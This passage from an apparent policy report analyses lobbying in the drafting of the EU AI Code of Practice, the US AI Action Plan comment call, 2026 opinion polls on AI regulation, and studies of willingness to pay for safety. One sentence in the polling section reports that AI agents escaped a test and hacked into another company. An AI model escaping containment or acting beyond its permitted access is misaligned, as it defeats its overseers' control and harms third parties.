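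Developers, as the Code's "main addressees", also had separate workshops with the drafters. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was published. The working groups met to discuss that draft only after its publication. Until then, other groups' views had reached the drafters mainly through an earlier written consultation, which received more than 430 responses.

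The drafters received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, with comments due by 15 January 2025, and the third came out on 11 March. A company with a large policy team could meet a deadline soon after Christmas more easily than a charity with one person working on the subject.

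In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. It reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops, which about 350 other organisations could not attend. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered, and they could not unmute themselves. They had to apply for a slot to speak about a document, sometimes before they had seen it. The Commission had promised everyone minutes of the developers' workshops, but sources told the campaigners that the minutes never arrived.

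Google had made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders did outnumber developers, but developers had more time with the drafters.

Corporate Europe Observatory also lists changes between the second and third drafts:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce | A risk for "potential consideration", in limited circumstances |
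| Datasets obtained from others | Developers carry out copyright checks | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for the change on discrimination, and both had objected to the copyright measures. But industry didn't get everything it wanted. Twelve digital trade associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

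Civil society groups also got a workshop, but only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the criticism. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reports a spokesman's reply that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account that developers had workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The Commission would have been more convincing if it had defended the workshops openly. The people who must carry out a rule can say whether it is practical, and, as one think-tank researcher told the campaigners, the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society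 at all. But this defence covers only some subjects, because developers know better than anyone whether a test works but have no special authority on whether mass discrimination is serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

In June the two campaign groups filed a separate complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) explains that the complaint concerned consultancies the Commission had hired to help run the drafting process. One, Wavestone, had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given them some influence over which points got noticed. The campaigners gave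 no example of a slanted summary. A professor of public management they consulted said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could still be a problem for democracy.

Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act raised a different objection in March 2025, writing that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that legislators had already agreed (ANSA, 2025). If they were right, stakeholders were renegotiating a decision that elected representatives had made. EU officials denied that industry pressure had watered down the final Code, which came out that summer, according to Dawn. The Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry into a possible mismatch between the Act and the Code. The Act requires developers to record the energy they use to develop a model, while the Code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances, according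 to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. In the classic theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, this can happen without bribery. Suppose a safeguard would cost each of five developers €50 million and be worth €1 to each of the EU's 450 million people. Its benefits would exceed its costs by €200 million. Yet every developer would have good reason to spend heavily on fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to defend a €1 benefit, so officials would hear almost entirely from the developers.

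The difference in resources is large. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a research group critical of corporate power. One participant in drafting the Code told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined.

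Developers also had a bargaining advantage that no meeting format could remove. The Code is voluntary, and Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign it without significant changes. A civil society participant predicted that the Code would be "a joke" if the developers refused to sign. Campaign groups had no comparable threat. When Reporters Without Borders quit, the drafting continued. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, but they worried that their presence made the process look fairer than it was.

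Officials can weaken such a threat by making the alternative to agreement unattractive. The AI Act did this to some extent, because its duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the Code, which is only one way of showing compliance. Officials could go further by announcing in advance that demanding rules of their own would take effect if the talks failed. Public money for civil society groups to hire technical staff would help reduce the imbalance in resources, though groups that depend on a government for money may hesitate to criticise it.

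A regulator can change its mind after meeting a company without having been captured. If a developer shows that a test gives meaningless results, the regulator should drop the test. The evidence about the Code also comes largely from campaigners, who had an incentive to pick out the cases where companies got their way. They had made a similar charge about the AI Act in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which argued that privileged access had largely kept out much-needed requirements for the models behind products like ChatGPT. The following month negotiators agreed on an Act that does regulate these models, although the campaigners say lobbying severely weakened the duties.

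### The open call for the US AI Action Plan

An open call for comments avoids some of these problems, since officials don't choose who takes part. In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March. It received 10,068 responses, according to IFP, a think tank that has built a searchable database of the recommendations. That is fewer than one response for every 30,000 Americans.

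According to Just Security, the respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable (which represents chief executives) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (a civil liberties group). The total number of submissions doesn't show how well the respondents represented anyone else. It counts a one-line message from a member of the public and a detailed proposal from OpenAI as one submission each.

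Collecting more public comments doesn't correct for self-selection. Suppose that 90% of the public mildly supports a rule and 10% strongly opposes it, and that opponents are 20 times as likely to comment. Opponents will then send about 69% of the comments. If the government extends the deadline and receives twice as many, the share will still be about 69%. Officials who read the comments for arguments may learn a lot, but if they count them as votes, they will wrongly conclude that most of the public opposes the rule.

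The question also favoured some answers. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the submissions, says the plan would set out the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Someone who wanted AI development to slow down would have had to start by rejecting the plan's purpose.

Little in the Action Plan, published in July 2025, can be traced to particular comments. Mintz found that the submissions respondents had published themselves covered the use of copyrighted works in training and whether federal rules should override state AI laws. The plan did not address copyright, but it partly met the wishes of opponents of state laws by telling federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. However, the president had ordered the removal of barriers to AI development in January, before the call for comments opened, so the administration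 might have discouraged state rules anyway. With 10,068 submissions, almost anything in the plan will also match a request that someone made.

American agencies that issue binding regulations normally have to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. The Action Plan was a policy document, so the White House had no such duty.

### Evidence of influence

Attendance figures show that people had a chance to speak. To show that they influenced a rule, a researcher needs a draft from before they spoke, a dated record of what they requested, and a later draft that is closer to what they requested. The researcher also needs some reason to think the change wouldn't have happened without them.

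The EU's treatment of discrimination meets most of this test. The second draft made discrimination a mandatory risk, Google and Microsoft asked for it to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. But the drafters may have independently concluded that the Act didn't support the stricter version. They may also have been responding to the American government, whose vice-president had warned in February that European regulation could "kill" AI. Reasons the drafters wrote down at the time would help show why they made the change.

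Changes that a powerful group opposed reveal more about whether drafters responded to argument or to bargaining power. If the drafters had strengthened the copyright rules after a submission from the European Writers' Council, against every developer's wishes, nobody could attribute the change to the writers' bargaining power. Their argument would most likely have persuaded the drafters.

A fair study would also count the requests that failed. Researchers could list every request from developers, copyright holders and civil society groups in one round and count how many reached the next draft. They would have to allow for groups that ask only for what they expect to get. In a future round, the organisers could test for favouritism by removing the names from half of the written submissions before the drafters read them. If developers' requests succeeded less often without names, the developers'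 arguments alone could not explain their success.

Even this would miss proposals that officials never drafted because they expected a company to refuse them. Detailed minutes of the earliest meetings with developers might reveal some of these proposals, provided the other participants received the minutes.

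## What opinion surveys show, and how far wording changes the answer

Most people never answer an open call for comments, and few belong to a group with a seat in negotiations, but pollsters can still reach them. In 2026, polls repeatedly found that large majorities of Americans favoured caution about AI. Officials writing a rule need a more exact answer, which is harder to get. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's was 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative offered.

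### The main American polls of 2026

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. In May, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters what AI regulation should prioritise and whether the United States should coordinate with other countries. In the same week of September, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos ran one poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and CBS News and YouGov ran another, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC followed in October with a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

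| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Fox News | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest or promote innovation? | 80% to 19% |
| | | | Coordinate with other countries or act independently? | 51% to 49% |
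| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Several questions on pace and competition | Most would slow AI down, very few would stop it, and most want to develop it faster than China |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Develop AI safely and responsibly or stay ahead of the world? | 73% to 23% |
| | | | Would slowing AI down be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| AP-NORC | October | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

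The Fox and Reuters/Ipsos polls have a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points. That margin accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for leading questions or for people who never take part in surveys. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but chance alone could produce a rise of that size.

### What holds steady

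The share of respondents who said AI was moving too fast hardly changed during the year. Pew found 63% in February, YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in early May, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. Over the summer, news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company, and by September large AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

The share answering "too fast" also barely changed when the options did. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was counted as undecided. Yet "too fast" was only one point higher in AP-NORC's poll than in Pew's, while the other two answers together were 14 points higher. The polls were eight months apart, so opinion may have shifted as well, but people without a firm view don't seem to have inflated the majority.

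Demand for more AI regulation is widespread. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. In Ipsos's *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 68% said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety.

Some apparent trends come from comparing answers to different questions. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. Two years later, 67% told Ipsos that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The six-point difference doesn't show that fear rose, because someone who expects uncontrollable job losses need not expect civilisation to fall. Gallup (2026) did repeat a question, so its results can be compared, and found a small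 drop in the share of Americans who trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, from 31% in 2025 to 27%.

Results for subgroups are less reliable than the totals, and polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more worried about AI. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite: 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or older. Fox News also found that 88% of older voters would put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of younger voters. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, whereas YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June found a smaller gap between the parties, at 71% and 66%.

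### Slowing down while staying ahead

In a September CBS/YouGov poll, most Americans said the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same week, only 23% said staying ahead of the world mattered more than developing AI safely and responsibly. The Reuters/Ipsos poll made respondents choose between speed and safety, while the CBS/YouGov poll allowed them to support both.

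Many Americans want both monitoring of the most capable AI systems and American leadership in AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that RAND, a research organisation, ran in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale of importance, 78% rated monitoring at 6 or more, and 72% rated American leadership that highly. Respondents could rate both goals highly without choosing between them, but a regulator who has to delay a release can't always satisfy both.

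*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when voters had to choose in December 2025, eight in ten favoured a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording makes caution more appealing, though. The Reuters/Ipsos question used the approving phrase "safely and responsibly", and anyone who preferred to stay ahead had to rank responsibility second. A harder question would ask whether the government should hold back the most capable American models for a year of tests if China might take the lead in the meantime. Some of the 73% would surely say no, but these results don't show how many. They also don't show whether people would give up three months of a lead or three years, which is what a government would have to decide.

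Opinion on working with other countries is weaker still. Voters in the Fox poll split almost evenly between coordinating with other countries and acting alone, with six in ten Democrats for coordination and six in ten Republicans for acting alone. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of coordinating with allies on standards and 26% against. "Allies" may sound more welcome than "other countries", and opposing one proposal is different from choosing an alternative to it. Neither result would show strong public support for signing a treaty or for refusing to sign one.

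### One survey, several answers

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It made people choose between two proposals instead of asking mainly about one at a time.

| Option with more support | Alternative | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% | 13% |
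| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% | 13% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% | 14% |

The ban would last until research proved the more powerful systems safe. A campaigner for the ban could quote the 63%, and an opponent the 21%. The institute reads the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition, which fits the other two pairings. Majorities preferred mandatory standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation, so their choices rank the three options consistently, which majority choices don't always do.

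In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is close to what the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. Only 21% chose the ban over mandatory standards. The two questions differ, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people, and some respondents may have trusted the standards to prevent uncontrollable AI. But an official who read only the agree-or-disagree result would badly overestimate how many people would choose a ban over standards.

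The questions on local data centres show more clearly how the alternative offered affects support for a ban, because the institute kept the wording of the ban identical. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when it included safety, security and worker protections. The institute also writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a data centre with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the choice between guardrails and a ban, where only 47% of all voters picked the data centre. They fit the pairing in which both options allowed it to go ahead, so they are little evidence of whether people would accept one nearby.

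The institute tested eight questions on federal oversight and found support ranging from 59% to 78%. It presents this as evidence that voters favor oversight however the question is framed. A majority did favor oversight on every question, but the range reflects differences in policy as well as wording, because testing by national security officials is a different policy from mandatory standards. Two of the questions come closer to isolating the effect of format. When voters chose between a formal review like that for new drugs and a lighter touch, 68% chose the review. When they were asked simply whether they supported or opposed a formal review before release, 65% supported it, a small difference of three points.

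The largest margin came from a comparison whose wording favored mandatory standards. These were described as addressing extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for illegal acts. Respondents were choosing protection from bioweapons, which a real standard might not provide. The choice between required and voluntary review is closer to a real dispute, since the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

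The institute describes itself as independent. It published its full question wording, and it reports that YouGov got similar results in 2023 when it repeated some of the institute's questions. The institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority*, also argues a case, and its summary presents the survey as proof of a single majority for binding oversight. According to one chart heading, every oversight measure tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but the report elsewhere puts Republican support for government-led standards at 61%. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but the survey questions are a better guide to the results than the headlines.

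The sample also calls for some caution. Respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and the institute weighted their answers to match the electorate. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,007 people. The survey is therefore about as precise as a random sample of about 540 people, and even that estimate doesn't account for possible differences between how panel members and other people think about AI.

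Wording matters most when a bill is in dispute. A pollster could describe the FRONTIER Act as a law that lets the government suspend a model that threatens imminent catastrophe, or as a law that lets one cabinet member take an American product off the market. Both descriptions fit the bill as introduced, and they might well produce opposite majorities.

### Answers made up on the spot

A non-attitude is an answer that someone without a view makes up because a pollster asked. Before they saw the question, few respondents can have thought about whether review of frontier models should be voluntary, yet 87% of the institute's sample picked a side.

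Answers from people who have no opinion can distort a result in either direction. Suppose 60% of people have a real opinion on a safety rule, and 75% of them favour it. If the other 40% pick an answer at random, the poll shows 65% in favour. If they all favour the rule because it sounds safer, the poll shows 85%.

Pollsters can reduce the problem by letting people say they are unsure or choose neither option. Nearly a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample were unsure or gave no answer on whether a slowdown would be good, even though 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for one. Questions about political parties show how much an extra option can matter. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) asked voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In AP-NORC's results, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. Fox surveyed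 registered voters and AP-NORC surveyed all adults, six months apart, but those differences probably can't account for such a large share. Many of Fox's respondents may have been naming the party they disliked less.

### A tendency to agree

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, which can come from politeness, haste or a wish to be helpful. It may have raised the institute's three highest results, which all came from agree-or-disagree statements: 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control, and 82% wanted proof of control before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. These ideas may also simply be popular. The off-switch question mentioned no downside, such as what else the switch might shut down, and didn't say how it would work.

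Pollsters can test for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans without first demonstrating control. If 82% of one half agreed with the original and 30% of the other half agreed with its opposite, at least 12% of people would have agreed with both. The test adds almost nothing to the cost of a survey, because each respondent still answers one question.

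In June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults about a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It estimated that 59% of the population agreed with the statement and 58% supported it. The close match shows that "agree" and "support" get similar answers, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards saying yes, since anyone with that bias would say yes to both.

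### How much people care

Salience is the importance people give an issue compared with others. In May, 77% of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Two weeks later, only 6% of 3,008 registered voters named AI when asked for their top two issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Asking about one issue at a time makes it look urgent, because respondents don't have to weigh it against others.

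Jain found that 27% of respondents thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, yet more than nine in ten of them still left AI out of their top two issues. They may have answered the extinction question lightly, in which case officials have little reason to act on the 27%. They may also have expected extinction far in the future, or thought that no politician could prevent it. If so, the fear is real, and AI's low ranking shows only that voters are unlikely to punish a politician who ignores it.

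People pay more attention to AI when it affects them where they live. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters in November opposed building data centres in their communities. Among adults in general, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed and 21% in favour, with almost a third on neither side. Residents have reason to form a view of a data centre because it is built at a specific site, makes noise and often requires a planning meeting. Opinion about a threshold for how much a model may help with bioweapons, which lacks these local effects, is more likely to shift once people have discussed it.

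### Asking for a probability

Officials might hope to get the numerical part of a risk threshold from the public. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average estimate for American adults was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. About 13% of people would have answered exactly zero.

All three summaries are accurate, but each could lead to a different headline. The average is high because a minority gave very large figures. Half the population would say 15% or less, and the largest group of respondents thought extinction very unlikely. Rethink Priorities advises anyone reporting such estimates to show the whole distribution.

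The answer format made an even bigger difference. In an earlier survey, the organisation offered verbal options, and an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". If half the population puts the chance at 15% or more, at least 16% of people would have to give both answers. Views may have changed between the surveys, or people may have had a different period in mind, but many respondents probably also don't connect the words with the numbers consistently. Someone with a vague worry may type 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 without meaning one chance in five.

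Rethink Priorities warns that people may not understand what different probabilities imply, and that the question's wording and answer options could strongly affect the result. Its respondents estimated how large the risk is, but a threshold depends on how large a risk people would accept. People who can't estimate the risk consistently are unlikely to do better at saying how much they would accept. Deciding whether to tolerate a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million is harder than saying whether companies should slow down.

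### Choosing between regulatory designs

Researchers can learn more by varying several features of a policy at once. In a conjoint experiment, they ask people to choose between pairs of invented proposals with randomly chosen features, then use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

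The aim of the regulation affected people's choices most. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the gap on the other two features. That figure understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. The 12-point gap implies that people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time when the aims differed.

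A split of 60 to 40 is much closer than the 80% to 19% that Fox News found for the public interest over innovation. Fox polled only Americans, whose preference for safety was among the strongest of the seven nationalities. But Lundgren and Tallberg also described the benefits of AI alongside its risks before each set of choices, and their respondents had two other features to weigh. Inattentive respondents also pull such results towards an even split. The main analysis includes people who failed an attention check, which told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, though the researchers also checked their results without them.

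The countries agreed less about who should regulate. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, and Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. People in five countries favoured international rules, while the Chinese favoured national ones and Americans leaned neither way, as they had in Fox's poll. In China, even the preference for safety was weak enough to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and self-regulation, departs from what Americans want. Their results support this conclusion on safety and government authority, but not on international cooperation.

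People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs cared less than others about safety relative to innovation, and cared more about government control. Stakeholder panels and consultations draw heavily on such people, so officials who rely on these sources may underestimate how much other people want safety.

The experiment covers AI at work, in policing and in war, but leaves out most of what makes frontier models hard to regulate. Respondents rated every kind of proposal above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, including those they tended to reject. These ratings could reflect broad support for regulation or a tendency to approve of any proposal, so respondents' choices between proposals are the better guide to their preferences.

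### Whom people trust

When the RAND survey asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, the most popular answer was "none of the above". The other options were the American government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and "no oversight necessary".

Sargent and colleagues count respondents who gave that answer as having no opinion. Some probably had none, but others may have considered every institution on the list and distrusted them all. A regulator would need to explain the options to the undecided and design something more trustworthy for the sceptics. A separate "don't know" option would have separated the two groups.

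Among the other answers, the two kinds of partnership were the most popular. People who rated monitoring as more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing one over "none of the above" by about 23%, and the odds of choosing the American government by about 12%. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership in AI leaned instead towards the American government or private firms.

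The question was about operating AI systems, though Sargent and colleagues present the answers as views on who should oversee them. Someone might trust a company to run a model and still want a government inspector to check it. Other polls suggest that many Americans favour such a division. In a May Fox News poll, 54% of voters gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI and 51% gave it to the federal government, so at least some voters chose both. CBS and YouGov also found that people wanted companies and government to manage AI together and had doubts about leaving it to companies alone.

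Americans are also reluctant to choose a single level of government. In an AI Policy Institute poll, only 16% wanted to keep states out of AI regulation altogether, while half would let states make their own rules until a federal law exists and 20% would never take that power away. The temporary arrangement was the middle option, and people who haven't thought much about federalism may have chosen it because a compromise sounds reasonable. The low support for barring states outright is therefore firmer evidence than the exact split between the other two options.

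### Findings that can guide a rule

Survey results are most useful to officials when they concern the direction of policy and hold across different wordings. American opinion on whether companies should be left to regulate themselves meets that standard. Voters preferred required review to voluntary review and government-led standards to company-led ones, and Americans in the conjoint experiment preferred government authority when the choice was bundled with other features. But in the polls on responsibility, many people wanted companies to keep a large role. Together, these results are good evidence against relying on voluntary promises alone, but they don't show which agency Congress should create.

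The evidence that people want slower development is also fairly consistent, but it doesn't give officials a schedule. The 63% and 82% figures don't establish support for a ban, since most people chose mandatory standards when those were available. American opinion on treaties and cooperation abroad is too divided and too sensitive to wording to support either side. None of these questions separates fear for oneself from fear for other people, so majority support for safety doesn't show whom people want to protect.

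Before officials use a survey result to decide on a rule, the pollster should ask respondents to compare the rule with the alternative officials are considering, and tell them the rule's drawbacks. A required safety test, for example, might delay new medical tools by six months. Supporters and opponents could write the description together, or each side could write one for half of the sample. If most respondents still support the rule after reading the opponents' description, officials can rely on that result far more than on a large majority among people who read the supporters' description.

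Pollsters should also question the same people again a few weeks later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center took a step in this direction by putting its core AI questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But matching totals can still hide changes in individual answers. If support is 65% both times, for example, a quarter of respondents could have switched from support to opposition while another quarter switched the other way.

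A survey meant to help set a risk threshold should also test whether respondents take in the probabilities. The pollster could ask one random group whether it would accept a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe in return for stated benefits, and ask another about a 1-in-a-million chance. If about the same share of each group said yes, respondents had not taken in the probability, and the survey would give officials no basis for choosing between two limits a thousand times apart.

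## Can concern for others' risks be measured apart from concern for oneself?

Two people can understand a risk equally well and reject it for different reasons. Suppose a pollster asks whether a developer may release a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth. One respondent says no because she wants to live, another, who is dying of cancer, for the sake of his children, a third out of concern for strangers, and a fourth mostly out of a wish for humanity to continue. The results would count all four answers as no, without distinguishing the reasons.

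A pollster could ask people for their reasons, but they may give whichever reason sounds best. For ordinary dangers, researchers can do better by changing who faces the danger and seeing whether the answers change. For example, they can compare answers about a bicycle helmet, which protects only the wearer, with answers about a safer junction, which protects everyone who crosses it. This method doesn't work for extinction, because whenever the respondent's own risk rises, everyone else's rises by the same amount. Her answers therefore can't show whether she minds the risk to herself or the risk to others.

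### Private devices and public programmes

Economists usually measure the value of safety by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for a benefit such as a small reduction in the risk of death. To test whether people value others' safety, they offer one group a device that protects only its user and another group a public programme that cuts everyone's risk by the same amount. One might expect people who care about others' safety to pay more for the programme.

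Johannesson, Johansson and O'Conor (1996), in *The Value of Private Safety versus the Value of Public Safety*, tried to measure the two concerns separately among car owners. One group could buy a safety device for their own car, and the other could pay for better roads that reduced the risk of a fatal accident by the same amount. The owners were willing to pay more for the device than for the roads, which the researchers called surprising. The answers did not seem random, because owners who faced more danger in traffic would pay more for the device.

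*Benevolence and the value of road safety* (Andersson and Lindberg, 2009) reports a Swedish survey that varied more precisely whom the measure protected. The 1998 questionnaire went to 1,950 people in the city of Örebro, where traffic killed or severely injured about two in every 10,000 inhabitants a year. Four of five equal groups considered renting a device that would cut its user's risk to zero. The fifth considered a city programme that would do the same for everyone, funded by a compulsory fee on all residents. Each person said yes or no to one price between 200 and 20,000 kronor a year (about $25 to $2,500). Those asked about a whole household saw prices twice as high.

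| Who would be safer | Average willingness to pay (kronor a year) | Compared with own device |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 3,161 | 100% |
| One of the respondent's children | 6,144 | 194% |
| The respondent's household | 5,388 | 170% |
| A relative or friend, asked about after the household | 1,037 | 33% |
| A relative or friend, asked about alone | 1,499 | 47% |
| Everyone in Örebro | 1,047 | 33% |

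These estimates are cautious because they use the lowest amounts that fit people's answers. Under a second statistical method, the child's device was worth 3.3 times as much as the respondent's own and the public programme 57% as much, although only the difference for the child was statistically reliable. The value for one child was higher than for a whole household, possibly because the questions about a child went to mothers, who had about two children each, while the household group averaged fewer than 0.5 children each.

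The amounts for children and friends are good evidence that people weren't purely selfish. The amount for the public programme is harder to explain. The programme protected the respondent as well as her own device would have, so even someone who cared about nobody else should have paid about 3,161 kronor for it. Selfishness therefore can't explain why the amount was about two-thirds lower.

### What the gap might mean

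In theory the gap depends on what people care about when they care about others. Let *V* be a person's well-being, *s₁* and *y₁* her chance of survival and her money, and *s₂* and *y₂* those of someone else. If a safety measure raises a person's chance of survival by *d*, the most she would pay for a private device is the *p* that leaves her exactly as well off as before:

*V*(*s₁* + *d*, *y₁* − *p*, *s₂*, *y₂*) = *V*(*s₁*, *y₁*, *s₂*, *y₂*)

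For a public programme that charges both of them the same tax *t*, the condition is:

*V*(*s₁* + *d*, *y₁* − *t*, *s₂* + *d*, *y₂* − *t*) = *V*(*s₁*, *y₁*, *s₂*, *y₂*)

*Private and public willingness to pay for safety* (Andersson, Levivier and Lindberg, 2019) compares three types of people. A selfish person ignores the other person's safety (*s₂*) and money (*y₂*), so she will pay the same amount for a public safety programme (*t*) as for her own safety device (*p*). A safety paternalist cares about the other person's safety but not his money, so she will pay more for the programme than for the device. A pure altruist cares about his well-being as he sees it, including the tax he has to pay. If she thinks the programme is worth less to him than it costs him, she will pay less for it than for her own device. If she thinks it is worth exactly what it costs him, she will pay the same for both,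 and the two amounts won't distinguish her from a selfish person.

To find out which kind of concern their respondents had, Andersson and Lindberg asked those who would rent a device for a relative or friend whether they would instead buy, at the same price, a voucher that the recipient could spend on the device or anything else. Only 14% agreed in one group and 18% in the other. A similar study offered people the chance to give nicotine patches or money to a smoker with diabetes. Of those willing to give patches, 81% would have given less in money. Most people in both studies seem to have cared more about the recipient's health than about their freedom to choose, though refusing the voucher doesn't rule out some concern for the recipient's wider welfare.

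Safety paternalists should have been willing to pay more for the public programme than for the private device, but they weren't. Andersson and colleagues pooled the 1998 survey with two later Örebro surveys, from 2004 and 2006, and found the same pattern. At a price of 1,000 kronor, 48% to 68% of people accepted the private device, while 25% to 31% accepted the public programme. Andersson and colleagues treat this as a failed test of validity, meaning that the answers may not measure what researchers intend.

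One possible explanation is that people don't want to force a tax on neighbours who value safety less than they do. *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies* (Beeson, 2020) describes a study by Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues that tested this by changing only how people paid. Respondents offered more for a public programme when each person would pay what it was worth to them than when everyone would pay the same tax. Other possible explanations are that people distrust public agencies, or that they enjoy giving a friend a device but don't enjoy paying a fee, neither of which involves concern for others' money.

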